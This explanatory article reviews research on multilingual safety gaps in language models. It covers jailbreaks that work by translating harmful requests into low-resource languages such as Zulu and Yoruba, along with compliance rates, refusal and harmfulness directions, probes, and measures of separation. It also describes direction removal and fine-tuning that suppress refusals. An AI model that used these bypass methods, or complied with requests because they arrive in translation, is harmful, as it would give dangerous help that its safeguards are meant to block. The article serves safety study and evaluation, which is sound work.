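# How well language models separate harmful from harmless prompts internally in low-resource languages

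## Refusal and hidden states across languages

Large language models learn dozens of languages from their training data, but most of their training to refuse harmful requests is in English. As a result, a model sometimes answers a request in Yoruba, Swahili or Amharic that it refuses in English. These are low-resource languages, meaning that little of a model's training data is written in them.

A model may fail to refuse a harmful prompt in a low-resource language for one of two reasons. Its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes from a prompt, may be similar for harmful and harmless prompts, which leaves it little to base a refusal on. Or the hidden states may differ clearly but still not lead to a refusal. To find out which explanation is right, researchers measure how far apart the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts are in each language.

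### Safety training and the translated request

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large multilingual collection, much of it from web pages. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on human preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters mark down bomb-making instructions and approve of polite refusals, the chatbot learns to refuse. Testers then attack the model, a practice called red-teaming, and developers fix the weaknesses they find.

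The second stage covers far fewer languages than the first. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) looked at 24 highly ranked models with published system reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

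A jailbreak gets a model to give an answer that its safety training should have blocked. Most jailbreaks add something to the request, such as a role-play or a string of characters found by computer search. Translation only changes the language of the request, and anyone with Google Translate can do it. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, still treated it as an attack because it defeats the safeguard. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, pointed out that the weaker protection also affects people who aren't attempting an attack, such as someone who writes to a chatbot in Swahili because it is their language.

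### The first measurements

Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard English collection, into twelve languages. They gave the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated its answers back into English and labelled each one by hand. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the instructions in English, but with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of instructions that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of those last four languages. The equivalent share for Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi together was 11%.

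The attack success rate for Hmong prompts depends heavily on how it is defined. GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong instructions, but two thirds of its answers were nonsense or irrelevant. Often it just identified the language or translated the request into English. Some studies define the attack success rate as the share of harmful prompts that a model does not refuse, others as the share that it answers harmfully. The rate for Hmong is about 95% under the first definition and 29% under the second.

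Deng and colleagues built MultiJail by having native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. Several later studies reuse these tiers. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the prompts in English, 3.6% in the high-resource languages and 10.2% in the low-resource ones, which were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For ChatGPT the figures were 0.6%, 4.3% and 14.9%. Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4, so the gap between 10% here and 53% for Zulu comes from differences in languages, prompts, translators and judges.

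### Recent models

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026) systematically reviews 50 papers, selected from about 1,500. It concludes that the gap persists and reports that most studies attribute it to pretraining, which leaves models with weaker internal representations of languages they have seen little of. But the review still opens its account of translated jailbreaks with the 79% figure from 2023, and it lists only three safety benchmarks for African languages. For newer models, readers have to consult individual tests, whose results disagree.

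Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, sent 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages to three small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They translated the answers into English and used an automatic classifier to judge whether the model had complied. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model complied with in five of the languages.

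| Model | English | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Results are far worse for Yoruba than for any other language, but it is the only one of the 14 below the 0.1% cut-off, so this is evidence about one low-resource language. The amount of training text can't fully explain the differences between languages, because Llama complied with a quarter of the prompts in Japanese, which is high-resource. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, added nine languages, five of them low-resource, and found that the same three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

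*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a much smaller gap between English and other languages for one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English. Across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave unsafe answers to 35 of the 375 prompts (9.3%). The rate did not exceed 10.7% in any one language, far below the 82.9% that Wang and colleagues reported for Yoruba. The two tests used different prompts and translation software, but the main cause of the difference is probably how the answers were judged. Wang and colleagues counted compliance, while the *Translational Note* counted unsafe answers, and a muddled answer in Yoruba can comply with a request without containing anything dangerous.

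There is less evidence on commercial models. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, but it used only 14 prompts per language, so each prompt changes the rate by about seven points. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested 47 translated prompts on seven commercial models and found that translation alone was mostly ineffective as a jailbreak. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time. *Section 8*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless-response rate of 97.84% on harmful requests, with minimal differences across seven languages. None of the seven is low-resource; the closest, such as Hindi and Korean, are medium-resource.

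A group of government AI institutes also tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Swahili and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safety in every language stayed within roughly 10% to 15% of the English level, based on a single run per language.

A low rate of harmful answers can also result from poor comprehension. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in several low-resource languages, few attacks succeeded on models that take both text and images, but the models also refused very rarely, probably because they did not understand the requests.

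Translating a harmful prompt, with no other changes, seems to get past large commercial models less often than it did in 2023, though Faruna's small test suggests the opposite. Some small open-weight models still fail badly in at least some low-resource languages. These are also the models whose hidden states outside researchers can read, since that requires access to the parameters.

### Hidden states and directions

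A model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a list of numbers, and it passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to each vector. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Another part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms what the vector already contains. If h(t, l) is the vector for token t after layer l, then

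h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

This vector is called the hidden state, or activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state contains nothing about the words after it. Researchers who want a summary of the whole prompt therefore read the hidden state at or near the end.

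A hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept can appear in that space as a direction. To find one for harm, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model, pick one layer and one token position, and average the hidden states of each set. The harmfulness direction is the difference:

harmfulness direction = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

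Suppose hidden states had two dimensions instead of thousands, with a harmful average of (5, 2) and a harmless average of (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (4, 0). Only the first number of a new prompt's hidden state then matters, and the larger it is, the more the prompt resembles the harmful set.

Researchers can also test how a direction affects the model's answers by adding it to the hidden states while the model is running, which is called steering, or by removing it. This is a stronger test than measuring alone, because a direction can separate two sets of prompts without influencing the answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) finds that one such direction strongly affects whether a chat model refuses. A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compares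 11 kinds of refusal and finds distinct directions among them, although steering along them leads to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether the direction that controls refusal is also the model's representation of harm. They used English prompts on three chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

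Chat software wraps each message in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens between the user's last word and the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues compared the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template. By both positions, the model has processed the whole request, so both hidden states could contain the same information. When the team deleted the template tokens after the instruction, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful AdvBench instructions dropped from 96% to 59%, and Qwen2's from 98% to 81%.

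The team then examined harmful prompts that a model had answered and harmless prompts that it had refused. At each position, they compared the hidden states for these mistakes with two averages, one for harmful prompts that the model had correctly refused and one for harmless prompts that it had correctly answered. The answered harmful prompts were closer to the harmful average at the last instruction token, but closer to the harmless average at the last template token. The refused harmless prompts showed the opposite pattern. So the hidden states at the earlier position mainly reflect whether a prompt is harmful, while those at the later position mainly reflect whether the model will refuse it.

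In a causal test, the researchers added a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. This separates harmfulness from refusal, because the correct reply to a harmless prompt, "No", looks like a refusal. Steering harmless prompts along the direction from the last instruction token flipped the reply to "Certainly", while steering along the direction from the last template token mostly left it at "No". If the two directions encoded the same thing, both would have changed the reply in the same way. In Llama 2, the directions are also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle).

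Models can also stop refusing harmful requests while the internal harm signal remains. When the team fine-tuned models on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but those requests scored about as high on harmfulness as they had before fine-tuning.

These are averages, and individual prompts don't always follow them. The team also used the harmfulness signal to detect harmful prompts that the models had answered. At the default threshold, it caught 94% of them on Llama 2 but only 59% on Llama 3 and 55% on Qwen2. Among jailbreaks, optimized character strings and role-play templates mostly suppressed the refusal signal, whereas persuasive rewording could make the request itself score as harmless.

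### Two possible failures

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, its hidden states may have failed to mark the request as harmful, or they may have marked it without triggering a refusal. Aziz and colleagues note that the answer alone doesn't show which happened. If the hidden states don't mark the request as harmful, the model probably needs more training in the language. If they do, it may be enough to adjust how strong the signal has to be before the model refuses.

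Measurements of hidden states can miss a model's recognition of harm, depending on which token they use. Wang and colleagues took their directions from the template tokens that close the prompt, and Aziz and colleagues took theirs from the final token. If Zhao and colleagues are right, these late positions mostly encode refusal. A model that rarely refuses in Yoruba could then show little difference between harmful and harmless prompts at these positions because it is about to answer both, even if it had distinguished them by harm a few tokens earlier.

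### The prompts behind the comparisons

Most of the comparisons use the same few sources. The harmful set usually starts from AdvBench, which contains 520 blunt requests for things like hacking scripts. The harmless prompts often come from Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions for training chat models. Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse by combining AdvBench with two smaller harmful collections, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, adding harmless prompts from Alpaca, and translating everything into 13 languages with Google Translate. Aziz and colleagues extended it to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each.

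Relying on machine translation is a weakness, especially for low-resource languages. A badly translated Yoruba prompt may no longer be harmful, in which case the model is right not to mark it as harmful. Wang and colleagues checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals.

AdvBench and Alpaca also differ in many ways besides harm. AdvBench is full of words like "hack" and "bomb" and Alpaca is not, so a model could separate the two sets by vocabulary alone. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) provides a harder set, built to catch models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "blow up a balloon", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Alarming words appear in both groups, so a model has to understand what a prompt asks for to separate them.

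## How separation is measured

In each language, the harmful prompts and the harmless prompts each produce a cloud of hidden states at every layer and token position. Separation is the distance between the two clouds relative to their spread. The separation gap is the difference between a model's separation in English and its separation in another language. Researchers use several measures of separation, which can give different results for the same hidden states.

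### Scores along one direction

The simplest approach reduces each hidden state to a single number. Aziz and colleagues scale the harmfulness direction to length 1, with μ_H as the harmful average and μ_N as the harmless one:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The harmfulness score of a prompt x is the projection of its hidden state h(x) onto this direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

The vector v is computed from ten pooled high-resource languages, and prompts in all 23 languages are scored along it. Scaling v changes the units of the scores but not their order.

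The score measures only a prompt's position along v. In the two-dimensional example above, English harmful prompts averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), so v is (1, 0). If harmful prompts in another language average (3, 6) and harmless ones (3, 2), the two groups are as far apart as in English, but both have an average score of 3 because their averages differ only in the second dimension, which the score doesn't include.

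The score also depends on the language itself. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that, in six models, a simple classifier could identify a prompt's language from its hidden state with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding. If the part of the hidden state that encodes the language is not perpendicular to v, it raises or lowers the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts in that language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a Llama model, where Swahili prompts had negative raw scores along the English direction even though harmful Swahili prompts scored higher on average than safe ones.

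### AUROC and the refusal threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUROC = P(s(harmful) > s(harmless))

Aziz and colleagues use 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts per language, so computing the AUROC means comparing 286,000 pairs and counting how often the harmful prompt has the higher score. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the AUROC, because the order of the scores stays the same.

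A refusal threshold, by contrast, is sensitive to such a shift. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of jailbreaks in 18 languages, treats refusal as a threshold decision, in which the model refuses if the projection of the hidden state onto a refusal direction is large enough. In a made-up example, a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in every group, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 6.

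| | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | AUROC | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 2 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
| Language A | 5 | −1 | 0.983 | 31% | 0.02% |
| Language B | 5 | 4 | 0.64 | 31% | 16% |

If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, AUROC = Φ((m_H − m_N) / (σ√2)), where m_H and m_N are the mean scores for harmful and harmless prompts, σ is the standard deviation of each group, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In English the means are 8 apart and σ√2 is 2.83, so the AUROC is Φ(8/2.83) = Φ(2.83), or 0.998. The model refuses prompts that score above 6. This threshold is two standard deviations below the mean for harmful English prompts, so the model refuses 98% of them.

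The model refuses 31% of harmful prompts in both Language A and Language B. In Language A, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts have both shifted down but still barely overlap. Lowering the threshold to 2, halfway between the means, makes the model refuse 93% of harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones. In Language B, the two sets of scores overlap almost completely. With the threshold at the halfway point, 4.5, the model refuses 60% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones. Lowering it to 2 would raise refusals to 93% of harmful prompts, but also to 84% of harmless ones. The same refusal rate can therefore result from shifted scores or from lost separation, and changing the threshold only fixes shifted scores.

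The refusal rate for harmless prompts helps show which of these has happened, since it is almost zero in Language A and 16% in Language B. Real models show both patterns. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 38.6% of harmful and 0.8% of harmless prompts in Swahili, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% and 39.8% in Yoruba. If these models worked like the made-up one, the AUROC would be about 0.93 for Llama in Swahili and 0.53 for Qwen in Yoruba. But the AUROCs Aziz and colleagues measured from the hidden states were far above 0.5 in every low-resource language. Qwen's refusals in Yoruba must therefore depend on more than a threshold on this score, so refusal rates can't replace measuring the hidden states.

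When AUROC is close to 1, a small difference in it can correspond to a large practical difference. The AUROCs for English and Language A differ by only 0.015. Yet if a developer accepts refusals of up to 1% of harmless prompts and sets the best threshold for each language, the model refuses 95% of harmful prompts in English but 75% in Language A.

### One vector with two names

Wang and colleagues also use a difference of means. They call it the refusal direction, while Aziz and colleagues call nearly the same vector the harmfulness direction. Other papers use these names for other vectors, as the table shows.

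| Study | Averages compared | Token | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Harmful and harmless, after filtering | Template tokens after the instruction | Refusal direction |
| Oppong and colleagues | Unsafe and safe | Last input token | Refusal direction |
| Aziz and colleagues | Harmful and harmless | Last input token | Harmfulness direction |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmful and harmless | Last instruction token | Harmfulness direction |
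| Zhao and colleagues | Refused and accepted | Last template token | Refusal direction |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Refused and answered, in English | Last template token | Refusal direction |

The dispute between Wang and Aziz is therefore partly about terminology. Wang and colleagues write that refusal directions are nearly parallel across languages, and Aziz and colleagues write that harmfulness remains readable in low-resource languages, but both are describing much the same vector. The teams also choose it in a similar way, by removing candidate directions from the hidden states and keeping the one whose removal reduces refusals most. That selection method makes "refusal direction" a reasonable name for the vector, whatever else it encodes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the distinction between harmfulness and refusal, and describe their analysis as "downstream" of the step in which the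 model identifies harm.

The filter that Wang and colleagues apply also ties their vector more closely to refusal. Before computing the averages, they give each harmful prompt a refusal score, based on the probabilities of the first token of the model's reply:

refusal score = log P(refusal token) − log P(any other token)

Refusal tokens are typical first words of a refusal, such as "Sorry" in English, and the team compiled a separate list for each language. A negative score means the reply is more likely to begin with another token. The team drops the harmful prompts with negative scores, then samples 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in each language to compute the direction.

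The filter probably removes few harmful prompts in English, because the models refuse nearly all of them. In a language where a model answers most harmful requests, the prompts that remain are an unusual minority that it tends to refuse. Their average representation may be far from the average for all harmful prompts in that language. A direction computed from them can show how the model represents requests it is about to refuse, but it is weaker evidence about how the model represents the harmful requests it answers.

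The rest of the disagreement is over how to measure separation. Wang and colleagues measure how tightly harmful and harmless prompts cluster into their two groups within each language, while Aziz and colleagues measure how well a single direction from high-resource languages ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. A language can score badly on the first measure and well on the second.

### Probes

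A difference of means uses only the centres of the two clouds. A probe also takes their shape into account. The usual choice is logistic regression, which learns a weight for every dimension of the hidden state and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h(x) + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

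Ifebi and colleagues train a separate probe in each language and test it with five-fold cross-validation. They split the prompts into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested on every part. The result shows whether the hidden states in a language contain any linear pattern that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts.

Testing on new prompts matters because hidden states have so many dimensions. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on 450 prompts, while each hidden state had 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 in Aya-Expanse-8B. With more dimensions than prompts, a linear probe can almost always fit its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. They therefore used cross-validation for their English scores and limited the size of the probe's weights so that it would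 rely less on chance patterns in the data.

Cross-validation doesn't correct for differences in vocabulary and length between AdvBench and Alpaca. Balani and Panda found that token count alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.69. Harmless prompts that differ this plainly from harmful ones are easy negatives, while those that resemble harmful ones, such as the harmless prompts in XSTest, are hard negatives. As with a direction, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found.

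A transfer probe is a stricter test. Balani and Panda train theirs only on English and apply it unchanged to nine other languages, so a high AUROC in one of them means that the pattern that marks harm in English also marks it in that language. A low AUROC is harder to interpret, because the model may have no pattern for harm in that language or may have a different one, as in the example where the clouds were 4 apart in a dimension that the English direction ignores. A second probe trained on that language can distinguish these cases, since it should succeed only if there is a pattern.

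Oppong and colleagues also apply an English probe to other languages, but they report its confidence, the probability it assigns to a prompt being unsafe. They treat low confidence as a sign that the languages have separate representations. In Language A, an English probe would also give most harmful prompts low probabilities, even though it would almost always rank them above harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues centre the hidden states before applying the probe, which can remove some or all of a shift like Language A's, depending on which average they subtract. AUROC avoids the problem because a constant shift doesn't affect it.

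### Silhouette scores

The silhouette score needs neither a direction nor any training. It compares distances between whole hidden states. For each prompt i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group, and b(i) its average distance to the prompts in the other group. Then

silhouette(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

and the score for a language is the average over all its prompts. A prompt at an average distance of 2 from its own group and 8 from the other scores 6/8, or 0.75. A score near 0 means that a prompt is about as close to the other group as to its own, and a negative score means that it is closer to the other group.

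Because every dimension counts towards the distance, variation unrelated to harm can hide a clear difference between the groups. Suppose the English scores from the worked example are one dimension of a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions. The group averages differ by 8 in that dimension and are equal in all the others, and every dimension has a standard deviation of 2 within each group. Two prompts from the same group are typically √(2 × 4,096 × 2²), or 181.0, apart, and two from different groups are √(32,768 + 8²), or 181.2, apart. The silhouette score is about 0.001, even though the AUROC along the dimension where the groups differ is 0.998.

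Real hidden states vary far more in some dimensions than in others, so the effect is rarely this extreme. Still, a low silhouette score doesn't prove that a model no longer distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. A higher score doesn't prove that it distinguishes them well either, because a very compact group has small values of a(i), which raise the score. Wang and colleagues give this explanation for why Yoruba scored higher than German in Llama, even though the model's refusal rate was far worse in Yoruba.

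Ifebi and colleagues project the hidden states onto a harmfulness subspace before computing silhouette scores, to reduce the influence of irrelevant dimensions. This subspace is a small set of dimensions that helped their probes separate harmful from harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues compute their scores from the unprojected hidden states, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

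### Comparing directions between languages

Some measures compare the directions themselves. Let r_en be the difference of means in English, before any scaling, and r_ℓ the difference of means in another language. Oppong and colleagues calculate what they call the signed retained component:

retained component = 100% × (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

The retained component is the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the English direction, as a percentage of the same distance in English. Because it uses differences within each language, a constant shift in a language's scores cancels out. It equals the cosine of the angle between that language's harmful–harmless difference vector and the English one, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. For literal translations into Swahili in Llama, the cosine is 0.46 and the retained component is 27%, so the Swahili vector is about 59%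 as long as the English one.

The retained component does not depend on spread. In the worked example, it is 75% for Language A and 12.5% for Language B. If the standard deviation in Language B were 0.2 instead of 2, the AUROC would rise from 0.64 to above 0.999, but the retained component would still be 12.5%. A small retained component makes it likely that harmful prompts fall below a threshold set for English, but it doesn't by itself show that harmful and harmless prompts overlap.

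Ifebi and colleagues compare subspaces instead of single vectors. In each language they take the weights of their probes, one set per category of harm, and keep the main dimensions that these weights span. They use only two categories, so each subspace is at most a plane. They then calculate the first principal angle θ, the smallest angle between any line in the English subspace U and any line in the other language's subspace V:

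cos θ = max(u · w), over all vectors u in U and w in V of length 1

If each language's subspace is a single line, and the harmful and harmless prompts are a distance D apart along their own language's line, then they are D cos θ apart along the English line, where θ is the angle between the two lines. That is half of D at 60° and only about 5% of D at 87°.

The angles range from 40–65° for high-resource languages to 85–90° for the lowest tier. An angle near 90° may mean that the model represents harm in that language along an unrelated direction, or that it does not represent harm in that language at all. Training a probe produces weights even when there is no pattern to find, and weights fitted to noise point in a more or less arbitrary direction. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always between 88° and 92° apart. The angle is therefore informative only together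 with the probe's AUROC within that language.

Moderate angles are also hard to interpret, because many sets of weights can separate the same prompts. Balani and Panda's English probes reached AUROCs of about 0.99 or higher in French and Spanish on two of the models that Ifebi and colleagues studied. Evidently, an English probe can still work at an angle of 40° or more from English.

### The choice of layer and token

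All these measures depend on which layer researchers take the hidden states from. In Qwen2.5-7B, Aziz and colleagues use layer 15, because removing their direction there reduces refusals most. For the same model, Balani and Panda use the layer where their probe is most accurate on English prompts, which is layer 13 with easy negatives and layer 23 with hard ones. In Aya, the best layer moves further, from 3 to 20. Their two conditions therefore differ in layer as well as in harmless prompts. Since they choose the layer on English alone, another layer might give a better result for Amharic or Telugu.

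Reporting every layer avoids this problem. Ifebi and colleagues do so, and their probes for Yoruba and Zulu come close to guessing only in the late layers, so a study that looked only there would report a worse result for these languages. Zhao and colleagues instead average over all L layers. Their measure of whether a model registers a prompt as harmful is

(1/L) × Σ [cos(h, μ_H) − cos(h, μ_N)]

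where the sum runs over the layers and cos is the cosine similarity. A positive value means that the hidden state is, on average, closer in direction to the harmful mean. The average can dilute a signal that is present in only a few layers.

The token position affects what a measure captures. Balani and Panda, citing Zhao and colleagues, write that their probe targets harmfulness. But they apply the chat template and then take the last token of the prompt, the position that Zhao and colleagues associate with refusal. The probe's AUROCs therefore probably reflect a mixture of harmfulness and refusal.

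Template tokens make languages easier to compare because they are the same in every prompt, whereas the last token of an instruction may be a full stop in English and a fragment of a word in Amharic. Llama-3.1-8B has five template tokens after the instruction, and Wang and colleagues obtained the most effective refusal directions from the first and last of these.

The token position where AUROC is measured also affects how to interpret it. A low AUROC at the last template token is ambiguous, but a high one is stronger evidence that information about harm is present if the model rarely refuses in that language. In that case, harmful and harmless prompts still differ when the model is about to answer most of them.

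## The view that weak separation explains the jailbreaks

Two studies from 2025 argue that language models answer harmful requests in languages other than English because their hidden states do not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones clearly enough. On this view, a low-resource language resembles Language B in the made-up example, where the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap so much that no refusal threshold works well. One study examines how training produces the overlap, and the other examines how the overlap leads to jailbreaks.

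### Before and after alignment training

Safety training is mostly in English, so it may increase the separation between harmful and harmless text mainly in that language. Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, tested this on seven open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The pretrained versions of six of these models are also public, so they could compare hidden states before and after the alignment training that follows pretraining.

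They used two collections of text. One has 5,000 sentences in each of English, Hindi, Chinese and German, half of them toxic. The other pairs toxic sentences with cleaned-up versions that often differ by only a word or two.

The researchers took the hidden state from the model's last layer for each sentence and reduced these states with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For Llama-2, they first kept the top two directions. In English, the difference between the toxic and non-toxic averages accounted for 0.8% of the variation before alignment training and 61.2% afterwards. That is a gain of about 60 percentage points, compared with 27 in German, 20 in Hindi and 10 in Chinese.

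Two directions captured only about half of the variation, so for the full comparison they kept ten and calculated the Bhattacharyya distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are d standard deviations apart, then

D_B = d² / 8 and AUROC = Φ(2√D_B)

In the made-up example, the English averages are 4 standard deviations apart, so D_B is 2 and the AUROC is 0.998, as before. The table gives the distances before and after alignment training. Llama-Guard-3 is a safety classifier built from Llama-3.1, so the two have the same starting point.

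| Model | English | Hindi | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.035 → 2.587 | 0.184 → 0.674 | 0.191 → 0.391 | 0.004 → 0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.304 → 0.837 | 0.031 → 0.175 | 0.081 → 0.077 | 0.021 → 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.111 → 0.964 | 0.540 → 0.372 | 0.126 → 0.210 | 0.003 → 0.016 |
| Llama-Guard-3 8B | 0.111 → 0.863 | 0.540 → 0.239 | 0.126 → 0.244 | 0.003 → 0.158 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.165 → 0.605 | 0.506 → 0.152 | 0.049 → 0.198 | 0.006 → 0.018 |
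| Gemma-3 12B | 0.209 → 1.162 | 1.244 → 0.394 | 0.107 → 0.230 | 0.005 → 0.075 |
| Phi-4 14B | – → 1.120 | – → 0.782 | – → 0.265 | – → 0.002 |

The distance between harmful and harmless prompts grew most in English in every model with a measurement from before training, and after training it was largest in English in all seven models. In Hindi, the distance shrank in four of the six models. If the two groups of prompts in Llama-3.1 were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC would have risen from 0.75 to 0.98 in English and fallen from 0.93 to 0.89 in Hindi.

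The pairs of toxic and cleaned-up sentences are a harder test because the two versions share a topic and most of their words. In Llama-2, the toxic and cleaned-up sentences stayed visibly separate in English after alignment training, but in Hindi they did not form distinct groups before or after it.

Verma and Bharadwaj base their explanation on *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025), which used the same distance and silhouette scores and found that models consistently separated safe from harmful prompts after alignment training. Training on human preferences rewards a model for treating acceptable and unacceptable text differently, which moves its internal representations of them apart in the languages of the training data. Because those data are mostly English, the separation increases less in other languages.

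The study is good evidence that alignment training reshapes English most, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because it used toxic sentences, which need not ask the model for anything. In Chinese, Gemma-2's distance was only 0.018, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.61, yet Wang and colleagues found that the same model complied with just 3.1% of harmful requests in Chinese. Each language also has its own set of toxic sentences, and the Chinese ones may be harder to tell apart from the harmless ones. That would explain why Chinese had the smallest distance in all seven models, including Qwen, which comes from a Chinese developer.

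The Hindi results don't fit the explanation well either. Verma and Bharadwaj give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions that Llama-3.1 refused in English but answered in Hindi. Yet after training, that model separated toxic from non-toxic sentences better in Hindi than in German or Chinese.

PCA can also hide a distinction, because it keeps the directions with the most variation, and those may not be the ones that distinguish toxic text. A small distance before training could therefore mean that the model already represented toxicity in a direction that the analysis discarded, and that training only made that direction more prominent. Verma and Bharadwaj also acknowledge that none of the languages they studied is low-resource. They class Hindi, Chinese and German as medium-resource.

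### Compliance in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) used harmful requests and measured both refusals and hidden states. The table shows the percentage of 572 harmful prompts that each of their three main models complied with, sorted by Llama's rate.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
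| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

After Yoruba, all three models had the most trouble with Korean and Japanese. Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. They apply the label loosely, in practice to every language except Yoruba. They highlight compliance rates above 10%, which Qwen exceeds in ten of the 14 languages, but they still treat Thai as safety-aligned with a rate of 21%.

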